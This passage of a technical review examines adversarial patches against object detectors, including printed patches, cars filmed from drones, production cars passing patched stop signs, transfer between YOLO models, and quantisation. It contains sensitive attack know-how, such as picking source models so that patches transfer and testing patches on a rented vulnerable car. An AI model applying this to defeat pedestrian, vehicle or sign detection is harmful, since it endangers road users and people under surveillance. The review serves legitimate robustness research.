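Thys and colleagues hid 73.5% of pedestrians from the detector by pasting their patch directly into the image files. Someone trying to avoid detection by a real camera has to carry a printed patch, so the detector's input depends on how the camera captures the print.

### Between the file and the detector

Printing dulls a patch's colours and brings its dark and bright tones closer together. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas imitated this in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* by multiplying each colour channel of the patch by a random factor of around 0.5 during optimisation. A green value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 became about 0.45.

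A filmed patch loses detail as it moves away from the camera. Suppose a camera's frames are 1,920 pixels wide and cover a width of 10 metres at the distance where a person is standing. A patch 40 centimetres wide is then 77 pixels across. The software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide for the detector, which reduces the patch to 26 pixels, and at three times the distance it is only 9 pixels across. Each of those pixels averages a block of the printed pattern, so fine texture turns into flat colour.

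If the person turns by 60 degrees, the patch also looks half as wide, and an arm or a lamp post may cover part of it. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 2.5 centimetres during a 1/60-second exposure, which blurs together any details smaller than that. A coloured lamp shifts every printed colour, and strong light can exceed the brightest value the camera records, which erases the differences between the affected pixels.

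The camera's software then corrects the colours, suppresses noise and sharpens edges, and video compression discards fine detail. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, cite 2024 work by Wei and colleagues in which differences in image processing between cameras strongly affected a patch's success. None of the experiments below varied compression on its own, so its share of the patches' loss of effectiveness is unknown.

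### One scene, one change at a time

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh at Graz University of Technology tried to separate these effects. They printed patches on ordinary paper and filmed them with a webcam in a single indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They then tried to reproduce each physical change digitally. A global patch, meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene, targeted YOLOv3. A local patch, meant to overlap the object it hides, targeted YOLOv5. Their detailed results cover only the global patch. They used full-size networks because lightweight versions such as YOLOv3-tiny would have required major changes to the software for making the patches.

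The patch's size, angle and position affected its performance roughly as expected. A patch 30% as wide as the image suppressed far more detections than one 12% as wide. The patch still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees towards or away from the camera, but lost its effect when rotated more than 20 degrees in the image plane. It also had to be near its target, and in digital tests it stopped working on the tennis racket once it was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. The printed patch was somewhat weaker than the digital one, but both followed the same pattern.

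When the team fixed the camera's exposure and turned up the lamp, the printed patch worked until the image began to clip. Beyond that point, the detector performed as well as it did without a patch. The digital patch worked at every brightness tested. Dimming the light made little difference.

The largest gap between printed and digital patches came from coloured light. The detector's mAP was 0.40 with the printed patch under a coloured lamp, but 0.14 with the digital patch under the closest digital imitation of that lamp, which made the attack look much stronger than it was. This happened although Schack and colleagues had trained a small neural network to match the colours of the real scene. The printed patch failed over a broad band of hues from blue to purple, while the digital patch weakened only slightly, and at different hues. Light from a real lamp interacts differently with paper,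 glass and plastic, which a single colour shift over the whole image cannot reproduce.

The experiment shows that a patch can pass a digital test for colour changes and then fail under an actual lamp. It used only one room and one set of objects, which is too little to estimate a general failure rate.

### Eighty per cent, on a screen

Patches meant to fool detectors on drones must also work at a distance and from a wide range of viewing angles. Shrestha and colleagues report success rates of up to 80% against such detectors in a white-box setting, but they pasted their patches digitally into photographs from VisDrone, a public collection of images taken by drones, and left physical tests for later.

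Their method optimises the patch under random changes in printed colour, contrast, brightness, noise and rotation. The targets were YOLOv5 Small, with 7.2 million parameters, and YOLOv5 Large, with 46.5 million, both in ordinary PyTorch with no mention of quantisation. Success means that the detector no longer finds an object it found before. For cars and the small model, the rate rose from 41% to 78% as the patch grew from 20% to 30% of the area of the object's box. (A patch that covers almost a third of a car is not discreet.)

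Without a patch, the small model reached an mAP of 0.66 over four classes. Random noise patches of the same size, used as a control, cut that to 0.40, and the optimised patches cut it to 0.11. Covering part of the object therefore caused nearly half of the drop, and a plain sheet of cardboard might do the same.

### Cars under printed patches

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed their patches and filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof of the car. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car so that the driver could park between them. The detector was a full-size YOLOv3 retrained on overhead photographs of cars.

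In Du and colleagues' example images, roof patches lowered the objectness scores of two cars from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, and ground strips lowered another car's from 0.91 to 0.29. All three scores fall below the 0.5 threshold they used to collect detections, but the two cars with roof patches would still pass a threshold of 0.3.

Woo and Lee ran new digital tests of the same designs and compared them with physical results. They credit the physical table to Du and colleagues, and the sites, heights and patch sizes match, so the two papers amount to one physical experiment. Their figures for the street scene, converted here to the share of the original objectness score that remained, allow a rough comparison:

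| Patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised, digital | Optimised, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.20–0.34 |
| Strips around the car | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.43 and 0.75 |

The roof patch was almost as effective in print as on screen. The strips were the stronger attack on screen but much weaker than the roof patch on the street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. In three measurements of roof patches in the car park, filmed from 60 metres, the car's detection score fell to 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 of its normal value. At 0.75, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67, and the detector would report it.

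The table of printed results has no row for a random pattern, so it doesn't separate the effect of the optimised design from the effect of covering the roof. Covering alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 25%, because the digital column suggests that it leaves about 70% of the score.

### The desert trials

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed some patches to the Jeep, including sheets four feet square, and laid others on the ground along its route. The team ran four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had retrained on aerial or satellite images, on the 22 video sequences.

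Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The detector drew no false boxes on the patch and still detected the Jeep, though sometimes as a "haul truck". The same attack was far more effective on screen, where the smaller patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.14 for the version of the detector trained on low-altitude drone images, while a random patch left it at 0.71. They conclude that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated.

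The team first checked for its own mistakes. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false boxes, so printing had not ruined the pattern. Digital patches also worked when pasted into the desert footage, which rules out the scenery as the cause. Scale was therefore the most likely cause. In the satellite images used for one patch, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres across. The printed sheet measured 1.2 metres, a fortieth of that. In a separate digital test, even shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely.

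The aim was also different. This attack, which Lee and Kolter published in 2019, raises the detector's overall loss and tends to fill the patch with false boxes, whereas Du and colleagues minimised the car's objectness. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a decoy on the roof of a Jeep would have drawn attention to the Jeep even if it had worked.

### Does better modelling recover the loss?

The usual objection to results like these is that the attackers didn't prepare their patch for the real world. Averaging the patch objective over random transformations during optimisation, as described earlier, should make the patch robust to them. Hartnett and colleagues used this technique for only one patch.

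That reply fits the difference from the work of Du and colleagues, who varied size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. But the one desert patch designed with modelled scaling, by factors between 0.5 and 2, worked no better than the others. This is weak evidence against the technique, since a factor of 40 is far outside that range. It does show that random transformations only help if they cover the conditions in which the patch is used.

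Du and colleagues knew the test conditions in advance. They trained on photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights, and scaled the digital patch to match the printed one. They also had full access to the detector. An attacker who doesn't know the camera or its height would need to train with a much wider range of transformations, and a patch trained for many conditions may work less well in any one of them.

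Woo and Lee's test of simulated weather is tentative evidence of such a trade-off, although the two measures gave opposite results. Adding rain, fog, snow and other effects during optimisation made the roof patch worse at lowering objectness on ordinary images (a reduction of 54% instead of 73%), but slightly better at lowering the detector's mAP (to 4.1 instead of 6.0). Woo and Lee conclude that weather modelling doesn't help, but only the objectness result supports this.

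When the attacker knows the site, modelling the patch's size and angle seems to recover much of the effectiveness lost to them. Coloured light is harder to model, and the Graz team could not simulate it accurately even with access to the real scene.

### A missed frame and a missed object

Nearly all of these figures describe single frames, but an alarm or a braking system acts on a sequence. If a patch hides a person in 80% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses them in ten frames in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second, so a system that raises an alarm after one detection would have about an 89% chance of catching the person within that time.

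In real footage, the distance, angle and light hardly change between consecutive frames, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose a miss follows a miss 95% of the time, and a detection follows a detection 80% of the time. The detector still misses the wearer in 80% of frames, but the chance of ten misses in a row rises to 0.8 × 0.95^9, or about 50%. The same per-frame miss rate can therefore describe a patch that hides its wearer only intermittently or one that does so for seconds at a stretch.

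Once a tracker is following a person, it can predict where that person will be during a gap in the detections. Trackers typically do this for less than three seconds, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind Underload). At 30 frames a second, an attacker would need up to 90 misses in a row to outlast the tracker, and in the correlated example the chance of that is below 1%.

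Tracking can also help the attacker. Many trackers ignore a new object until it has been detected in several consecutive frames, to filter out false detections. If the tracker requires three, and the detector finds the patched person in 20% of frames independently, the chance of detecting the person in any given three consecutive frames is 0.8%. Someone who puts on the patch before entering the scene therefore has an advantage over someone who puts it on in view of the camera.

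### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

Wang and colleagues tested whole systems by driving four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. The signs carried patches from three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which the team had recreated using YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and patch, three times each, at 5 mph.

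Twenty-eight of the 30 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for patches tested on unseen research models. These cars are the only systems in this section that ran on their own production hardware, but the manufacturers don't disclose the networks or their precision. The attacks were also black-box, so the failures reflect both losses from printing and filming and the difficulty of transferring a patch to an unseen model.

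The team also found that some cars remember signs, which makes the signs harder to hide. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there. Unlike a tracker, these cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its location, however long that takes. A patch meant to hide a stop sign from them therefore has to work throughout the approach.

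Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. They divide the approach into n distance bands and measure f_i, the share of frames in band i in which the detector misses the sign. The chance that the whole system misses it is then

Π f_i^(d/(n·v·t))

where Π means multiplying over all bands, d is the distance at which the detector would normally first see the sign, v is the speed of the car and t is the time the system needs to memorise a sign. They applied it to printed patches outdoors, with full access to the detectors, so transfer played no part here. The table gives the share of frames in which each patch hid a stop sign, in per cent.

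| Distance to the sign | RP2 on YOLOv2 | SIB on YOLOv3 | FTE on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average of the bands | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Whole approach, by the formula | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

If the car covers 5 metres in the time it takes to memorise a sign (0.45 seconds at 25 mph), the exponent is 1 and the patch's overall success rate is the product of its rates in the six distance bands. For RP2, this is 0.65%. The 6.6% in the table is higher because it averages over several speeds and memorising times, and some combinations leave the car only a few chances to memorise the sign. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but it failed in nine out of ten frames between 5 and 10 metres, a stretch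 the car still had to drive through.

The formula gives only an estimate, because it treats the bands as independent and assumes that the average over a band's frames equals the chance of going undetected throughout that band. Memory of signs also can't explain every failed attack on real cars. All six attacks on stop-sign detection failed against the one model that showed no such memory, while the model on which two attacks succeeded kept signs in memory for a minute.

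If a car remembers the signs it has detected, an attacker who wants it to see a sign that isn't there has an advantage, because one success anywhere along the approach is enough. Hiding a sign requires success in every stretch of the approach. With a 50% success rate in each of five independent stretches, an attack would hide a sign 3% of the time and create a false one 97% of the time. In the white-box tests of SIB, the estimated success rate over the whole approach was 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for creating one.

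### How serious is the threat?

Hartnett and colleagues also argue, independently of success rates, that a patch is only worth worrying about if it does better than the alternatives. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, and someone who wants to hide a vehicle can use camouflage. They concede that a missing or covered sign would also fool some human drivers, which a particular attacker may not want. A patched sign still looks like a stop sign to a person, so nobody may think to repair it.

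The low average success rate in the car tests suggests that a patch printed to work on any passing car will probably fail. The risk is greater for owners of the one vulnerable model, on which two published attacks worked in every run. An attacker could rent that model, try several patches in an empty car park, as the researchers did, and keep the one that works. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

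## Are smaller detectors easier to fool, and does a patch made for one fool another?

Embedded devices usually run the small versions of detectors, and an attacker often has to make the patch on a different model from the one in the camera. The networks in this section all ran at full precision. A later section covers whether an attack made on a full-precision model also works on its quantised copy.

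### The nano version loses more

Gala, Molleda and Usamentiaga (2025) tested patches on YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10. The patches were naturalistic, meaning that optimisation was restricted to patterns that resemble an ordinary picture. On INRIA and MPII, two sets of photographs of people, the larger models were more robust, while the smaller ones ran faster on edge devices.

Small models also score lower on clean images, so a low score under attack doesn't prove that they are easier to fool. *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) has figures that can help check whether they are, although these concern pixel-level perturbations, not patches. Apostolidis and Papakostas ran 42 pretrained YOLO models on 5,000 COCO images altered by two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value once, by the full limit ε, in the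 direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps, as TOG does.

The table shows the strongest setting, ε = 0.1, or about 25 of the 256 brightness levels. The last two columns show the points lost divided by the clean mAP.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Clean mAP | Points lost, FGSM | Share lost, FGSM | Share lost, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 2.7 | 31.1 | 11.1 | 36% | 26% |
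| YOLOv5x | 97.3 | 49.9 | 8.6 | 17% | 11% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.2 | 33.8 | 11.3 | 33% | 23% |
| YOLOv8s | 11.2 | 41.4 | 10.8 | 26% | 17% |
| YOLOv8m | 25.9 | 46.9 | 8.8 | 19% | 13% |
| YOLOv8x | 68.2 | 50.7 | 7.2 | 14% | 10% |
| YOLO11n | 2.6 | 36.8 | 12.1 | 33% | 22% |
| YOLO11x | 56.9 | 51.6 | 6.5 | 13% | 8% |

YOLOv8n lost about 1.6 times as many accuracy points as YOLOv8x. It also started from a lower clean accuracy, so the share it lost was 2.4 times as large.

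The same correction undoes the paper's main finding, that YOLOX is the most robust version. YOLOX-X lost only 4.3 points to FGSM, but its clean mAP had already fallen from 51.1 to 35.4 when Apostolidis and Papakostas resized the images to 640 by 640 pixels for the attack. It lost 12% of that lower score, about the same share as YOLO11x. Among the small models, YOLOX-S still has a modest lead, losing 21% compared with 24% for YOLO11s.

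### Easier to fool, or just more sensitive to noise?

These attacks were surprisingly weak. YOLOv8n lost 1.4 of its 33.8 points at ε = 0.03, almost the same limit at which Chow and colleagues wiped out their detectors' accuracy. Ten steps of PGD also did less damage than one step of FGSM, although PGD normally does more when the attacker has the target's gradients.

A likely reason is that the gradients came from another network. Apostolidis and Papakostas call the attack black-box and don't name the model they used to make the perturbations. Their PGD step of 0.1 was also at least as large as every limit they tested, so each step could overshoot and lose the benefit of taking ten steps. Either way, the table mostly shows how well each detector withstands perturbations made without its own gradients.

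Gaussian noise produced a similar gap between model sizes, reducing YOLOv8n's mAP by 27% and YOLOv8x's by 12%, so much of the small models' extra loss may be a general sensitivity to noise. Pixelation, which lowers the image's resolution, reduced mAP more for the larger YOLO11x (19%) than for YOLO11n (14%), perhaps because the larger network relies more on fine detail. Some nano models also lost fewer mAP points than larger models on blurred images, but for YOLOv8 and YOLO11 this advantage disappears when the losses are measured as a percentage of each model's original mAP.

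The confidence threshold used on a device could add to a small model's disadvantage. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, and the nano version gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.45 while the extra-large version gives 0.85. In logits, the raw scores that the network converts to confidences, the nano version is 0.9 above the threshold and the extra-large version is 2.8 above it. A patch would have to lower the extra-large version's raw score about three times as far to make it miss the pedestrian.

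An attacker who has the target's gradients can overcome that difference. Against TOG, for example, the larger version of YOLOv3 did no better than the MobileNet one. A larger model may therefore help against an attack made on a different model, but it is a poor defence against someone who has the weights.

### Why an attack carries over, and why it stops

Detectors trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar features, so a change that harms one often harms another. In the earlier worked example, 1.2 million small pixel changes lowered a raw score by 3.8 and the confidence from 0.90 to 0.17. Suppose 80% of those changes also lower a second detector's score, while the other 20% raise it. The increases cancel part of the effect, so the score falls by only 2.3 and the confidence drops to 0.48, which still counts as a detection. About 93% of the changes would have to lower the second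 detector's score for its confidence to fall below 0.25.

The backbone appears to influence how well an attack made on one detector works on another. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, made pixel-level perturbations on one detector and tested them on others. Their most effective attack, OSFD, manipulates the features inside the network. The table gives the percentage of its mAP that each target detector lost on the VOC test images.

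| Target and its backbone | Made on YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | Made on Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Made on Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| YOLOX-l (CSPNet) | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
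| DINO (Swin-L) | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

The perturbation made on Faster R-CNN cut mAP by more than 93% for each of the three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, but by at most 78% for the others. DINO's mAP fell most under the perturbation made on Mask R-CNN, the only source detector that, like DINO, has a backbone from the Swin family.

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, but their figures show poor transfer only to DINO. DETR, a transformer detector with a convolutional backbone, lost about 90% or more every time. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, still lost 85.5% to a perturbation made on YOLOv3. DINO differs from the other detectors in several ways, including the size of its backbone, and would also be hard to fit on the embedded devices discussed here.

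OSFD took 44 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, so an attacker couldn't use it on live video. Older attacks transfer much less well, even between networks with the same name. Winter and colleagues applied TOG to two implementations of YOLOv3. The untargeted attack cut mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the TOG team's own version, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the version in MMDetection, a widely used software library. The vanishing attack cut mAP to 17.2 on the TOG team's version and 66.9 on the MMDetection version.

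Preprocessing, such as resizing, can also weaken an attack. AFOG, a recent attack on transformer detectors, reduced DETR's mAP to 13.2 on images at the size the attack uses. When Winter and colleagues resized the same images to their original dimensions, the mAP was 66.6, compared with 80.3 without an attack. Two cameras with the same weights but different resizing software may therefore respond differently to the same perturbation.

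Detection heads also differ between models. YOLOv7 predicts an objectness score, which a patch can be trained to lower, but YOLOv8 does not. Such a patch can still work on YOLOv8 if it disrupts features that both heads rely on, but it was not trained to lower YOLOv8's class scores.

### Twenty-eight detectors, 280 patches

The broadest test of patch transfer is by Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They trained ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried every patch on every detector. The detectors came from the YOLOv7, v8, v9 and v10 groups, YOLO-NAS (a YOLO whose architecture was found by automated search), and RT-DETR, the only group outside the YOLO family. All used the official weights trained on COCO.

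The method followed Thys and colleagues, with the loss adapted to each type of detection head. The optimiser lowered the highest objectness score for YOLOv7 and the highest class score for most of the other detectors. YOLOv10 has two heads, so its loss added together the highest score from each. Each square patch covered the centre of a person, and its sides were three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. For a box of 100 by 250 pixels, the patch measures 75 by 75 pixels and covers 22.5% of the area.

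Bayer and colleagues found that patches trained on the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, while those trained on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models, n and s, transferred worst. Within a group, patches trained on larger networks were usually better. The ranking was similar on COCO and on INRIA, whose training images the team had used to make the patches. The results are presented as colour-coded maps without numbers, so they show the order but not how often a patch would hide someone.

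Patches from almost every other group damaged YOLO-NAS more than patches trained on YOLO-NAS itself, and the same was largely true of RT-DETR. This is odd, because an attacker with the target's gradients should do at least as well as one without them. The usual suspicion in such cases is that the optimiser got stuck and missed stronger patches. If so, the patches trained on these two models may have transferred poorly because they were weak against every model. A weak direct attack on YOLO-NAS therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

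YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 were also the most resistant to patches made for other groups of detectors, when the network was large enough. This agrees with Gala and colleagues' finding about size. RT-DETR resisted patches made for YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better than YOLO-NAS did, but although it is a transformer, it was not immune to patches made for convolutional networks.

Bayer and colleagues also compared the patches by plotting the features that an image classifier extracted from them. Patches from the same architecture group tended to cluster. The clusters furthest from the centre, from RT-DETR and YOLOv8s, contained the patches that did the least damage overall. Patches that transfer well may therefore contain features that many detectors respond to, while outlying patches may depend on features peculiar to a single network.

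A plain square of medium grey, which needed no optimisation, affected all 28 detectors. Bayer and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the networks learned to ignore this shade because training software commonly uses it to fill the empty margins around images. The result shows why a study of transfer needs plain squares as a control.

A nano detector is relatively easy to fool but a poor model to train a patch on. An attacker who wants to fool a camera running YOLOv8n may do better by training the patch on a large YOLOv9 or YOLOv10 model, even if they have the exact YOLOv8n weights.

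### Training one patch on several detectors

An attacker who can't identify the target can train the patch on several detectors at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the losses

Σ α_m · L_m(P)

where L_m is the detection loss of patch P on model m and α_m is the weight given to that model. The principle is the same as for random rotations and sizes. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network does nothing for the other terms in the sum, so the optimiser has a reason to look for weaknesses that all the models share.

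Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built on this idea in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, AdvAD, trains a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. The loss for each model is the average objectness confidence multiplied by a classification loss, plus the usual total-variation penalty. AdvAD also blanks out a random square of the patch at some training steps, so that the effect can't depend on one small area.

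AdvAD adjusts the weights as it goes, by the rule

α_m ← α_m − η · ∂L/∂α_m

where L is the total loss and η a small step size. Because the total is a weighted sum, its derivative with respect to α_m is simply that model's own loss. Suppose two models start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. The weights become 0.42 and 0.48, or 0.47 and 0.53 once they are rescaled to add up to 1. The rule thus shifts effort towards the detector that the patch already fools. Zhu and colleagues intend this, to stop one stubborn model from dominating, but a min–max method would do the opposite and concentrate on the hardest model. The choice made little difference here. With the adjustment switched off, mAP rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

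The next table shows mAP on COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.45, with the patches pasted in digitally. An asterisk marks a detector that was not used to train the patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white square | 53.8* | 45.6* | 52.1* |
| AdvPatch, trained on YOLOv5s | 25.2 | 33.6* | 37.5* |
| AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1* |
| AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9* | 21.0 |
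| AdvAD, on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2* | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| AdvAD, on all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

SSD is the fair test of the standard version because it is the only detector not used to train it. SSD's mAP was 32.1 with the AdvAD patch, compared with 37.5 with AdvPatch, an earlier method trained on one model, and 52.1 with a white square. AdvPatch therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of AdvAD's reduction in mAP beyond the effect of the white square. On PASCAL VOC, AdvAD's advantage over AdvPatch on SSD shrank to 2.5 points, and on YOLOv5 AdvAD did slightly worse.

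Unexpectedly, YOLOv5's mAP was lower under a patch trained on the other two detectors (28.2) than under one trained on YOLOv5 and SSD (33.1). The weighting rule might explain this, because it would favour SSD if SSD was easier to fool than YOLOv5, and SSD's mAP did drop to 21.0. Chance differences between training runs could also explain it, so differences of a few points between rows of this table are weak evidence for any particular combination of models.

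Several of AdvAD's additions also did little for transfer. Without the classification loss, the patch was slightly more effective on the unseen SSD (30.3) but less effective on Faster R-CNN (34.2). Random blanking helped by one point on SSD.

Zhu and colleagues then placed the patches on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and printed some to film around vehicles and people, outdoors and indoors. They describe the success rates as high but give example frames instead of figures. The frames show that a printed patch can work in some views, but not how often it fails. The desert trials and the tests on production cars suggest that the failure rate is the more important question.

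Training an attack on more than one model doesn't guarantee that it will transfer to others. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, a pixel-level attack named CAA used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together as source models. At its stronger setting, it cut their mAP by 92% and 96% respectively and DETR's by 55%, but YOLOX-l's by only 11% and DINO's by only 4%. Two source models may be too few to represent the range of detectors in use.

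### Close relatives and unfamiliar tasks

Patches transfer better between versions of one detector design. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026) describes patches for YOLOv8 that attack the predicted boxes and classes together. On MAR20, a collection of aircraft images, they had an average success rate of 78.86% against YOLOv8 models, and the average stayed above 65% when patches made for one variant were used against another. The patches aim to cause both missed aircraft and false detections, so these rates are not comparable with counts of people hidden from a detector. The experiment doesn't show how well the patches would work against SSD or RT-DETR.

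In *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) tested whether ten published patches made for other tasks could hide drones from medium-sized YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 models. Five patches came from work on hiding aircraft from aerial cameras, four from Thys and colleagues, and one from Brown and colleagues. Quaranta fine-tuned each model (trained it further on new images) twice, once on real photographs of drones and once with synthetic images added.

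The most damaging patch cut mAP50 by 23.0 points on YOLOv5 with synthetic images, but by 2.3 to 9.8 points on the other five models. Quaranta finds YOLOv10 the most resistant, but with this patch YOLOv10 lost about as much on average (6.3 points) as YOLOv8 (5.9). The clearer difference is therefore between YOLOv5 and the two newer versions.

The same patch appears to have lowered recall on all six models in the thesis, by 3 to 17 points. The thesis states that recall sometimes rose under attack, but the column headings in its results seem to be in the wrong order. The F1 score is calculated from precision and recall, and the values fit its formula only if the column headed "F1" contains recall.

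Quaranta then drew a patch by hand, using three sets of concentric circles to imitate the best published patches. Without any optimisation, it cut mAP50 by 19.2 points on the weakest model, close to the 23.0 points from the best published patch. Much of the effect that carried over may therefore have come from covering the drone and from the bold, eye-like shape, and little from the optimised detail.

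Several things changed at once in this test, including the object, the weights and the print quality, which differed because Quaranta copied the patches from the papers and enlarged them. The result is therefore better evidence about reusing an old patch than about a determined attacker. Patterns that Quaranta optimised directly on the three versions and repeated over the drone's whole surface reduced detection by all three.

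### A secret model with public ancestors

If a company puts a public YOLO model in a camera without changing the weights, an attacker can download the likely candidates even if the company doesn't disclose which model it used. The attacker can train a patch on each candidate or on all of them together, and the set will probably include the right model. The attack is then nearly white-box, apart from the camera's own image processing and any conversion to low precision.

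Fine-tuning the weights on private images changes the detector that the attacker has to fool. It is unclear how much protection this gives, because none of the experiments above made a patch on public weights and tested it on a fine-tuned copy. Bayer and colleagues used official weights throughout, and Quaranta used published patches from work on other models. The results for the two versions of YOLOv3 in the TOG comparison suggest that different weights can stop a fragile attack. But a fine-tuned copy keeps the backbone design and starts from the same features, and Bayer and colleagues cite work by Staff and others in which attacks transferred better the more training data two detectors shared.

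The owner can run the missing test by making patches on the public ancestor and on larger models from the same and newer families, then trying them on the private model, with a plain grey square and a white one as controls. Using only the small public version as a source would probably understate the risk, because patches made on YOLOv8n and YOLOv8s did poorly.

Keeping a detector's weights secret offers less protection if the attacker can see its outputs. *Patch of Invisibility* proposes a black-box method that improves a patch directly against the target detector. An attacker who buys the same camera and can see its boxes and scores could use such a method, even if the camera's weights differ greatly from the public ones.

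## What does quantisation do to a detector that nobody is attacking?

An 8-bit detector usually misses some objects that its full-precision original finds, even in clean images. If researchers test a patch on the 8-bit version but compare the result with the original's accuracy on clean images, they will attribute losses caused by rounding to the patch. The fair baseline is the 8-bit detector's own accuracy on clean images.

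### Five sizes of one detector

Karimov and colleagues converted all five sizes of YOLO12 to several formats and tested them on COCO. The table gives mAP50-95 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the time per image in milliseconds. INT8 here means static quantisation, calibrated on clean photographs.

| Model | mAP, FP32 | mAP, INT8 | Points lost | Share lost | Time, FP32 | Time, FP16 | Time, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
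| Nano | 40.5 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 18% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Small | 47.6 | 41.1 | 6.5 | 14% | 8.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 48.5 | 3.7 | 7% | 20.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Large | 53.5 | 50.8 | 2.7 | 5% | 30.3 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| Extra-large | 55.1 | 52.0 | 3.1 | 6% | 61.3 | 18.2 | 18.4 |

The nano model lost more than twice as many points as the extra-large one, and its loss was three times as large relative to its original accuracy. These tests all ran on a desktop RTX 2070, so the times don't apply to an embedded device.

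FP16 lost at most 0.04 points and was faster than INT8 at every size, although Karimov and colleagues describe INT8 as the fastest format. Results on embedded hardware are mixed. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, used a Jetson Orin NX to time 26 networks that estimate the number of people in a crowd without drawing boxes. Four of them ran slower in INT8 than in FP16, and the speed of the INT8 versions depended strongly on how much time they spent converting data between formats. Integer-only accelerators can't run FP16.

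The dynamic 8-bit versions of YOLO12 matched FP32 to four decimal places at all five sizes. The conversion may not have taken effect in these runs, because rounding the weights to 8 bits should change the fourth decimal at least slightly, and even FP16 changed it for four of the five models. A small loss is more plausible, and *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) reports a loss of up to 0.1 points for YOLOv8 under dynamic quantisation.

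### Noise, blur and compression

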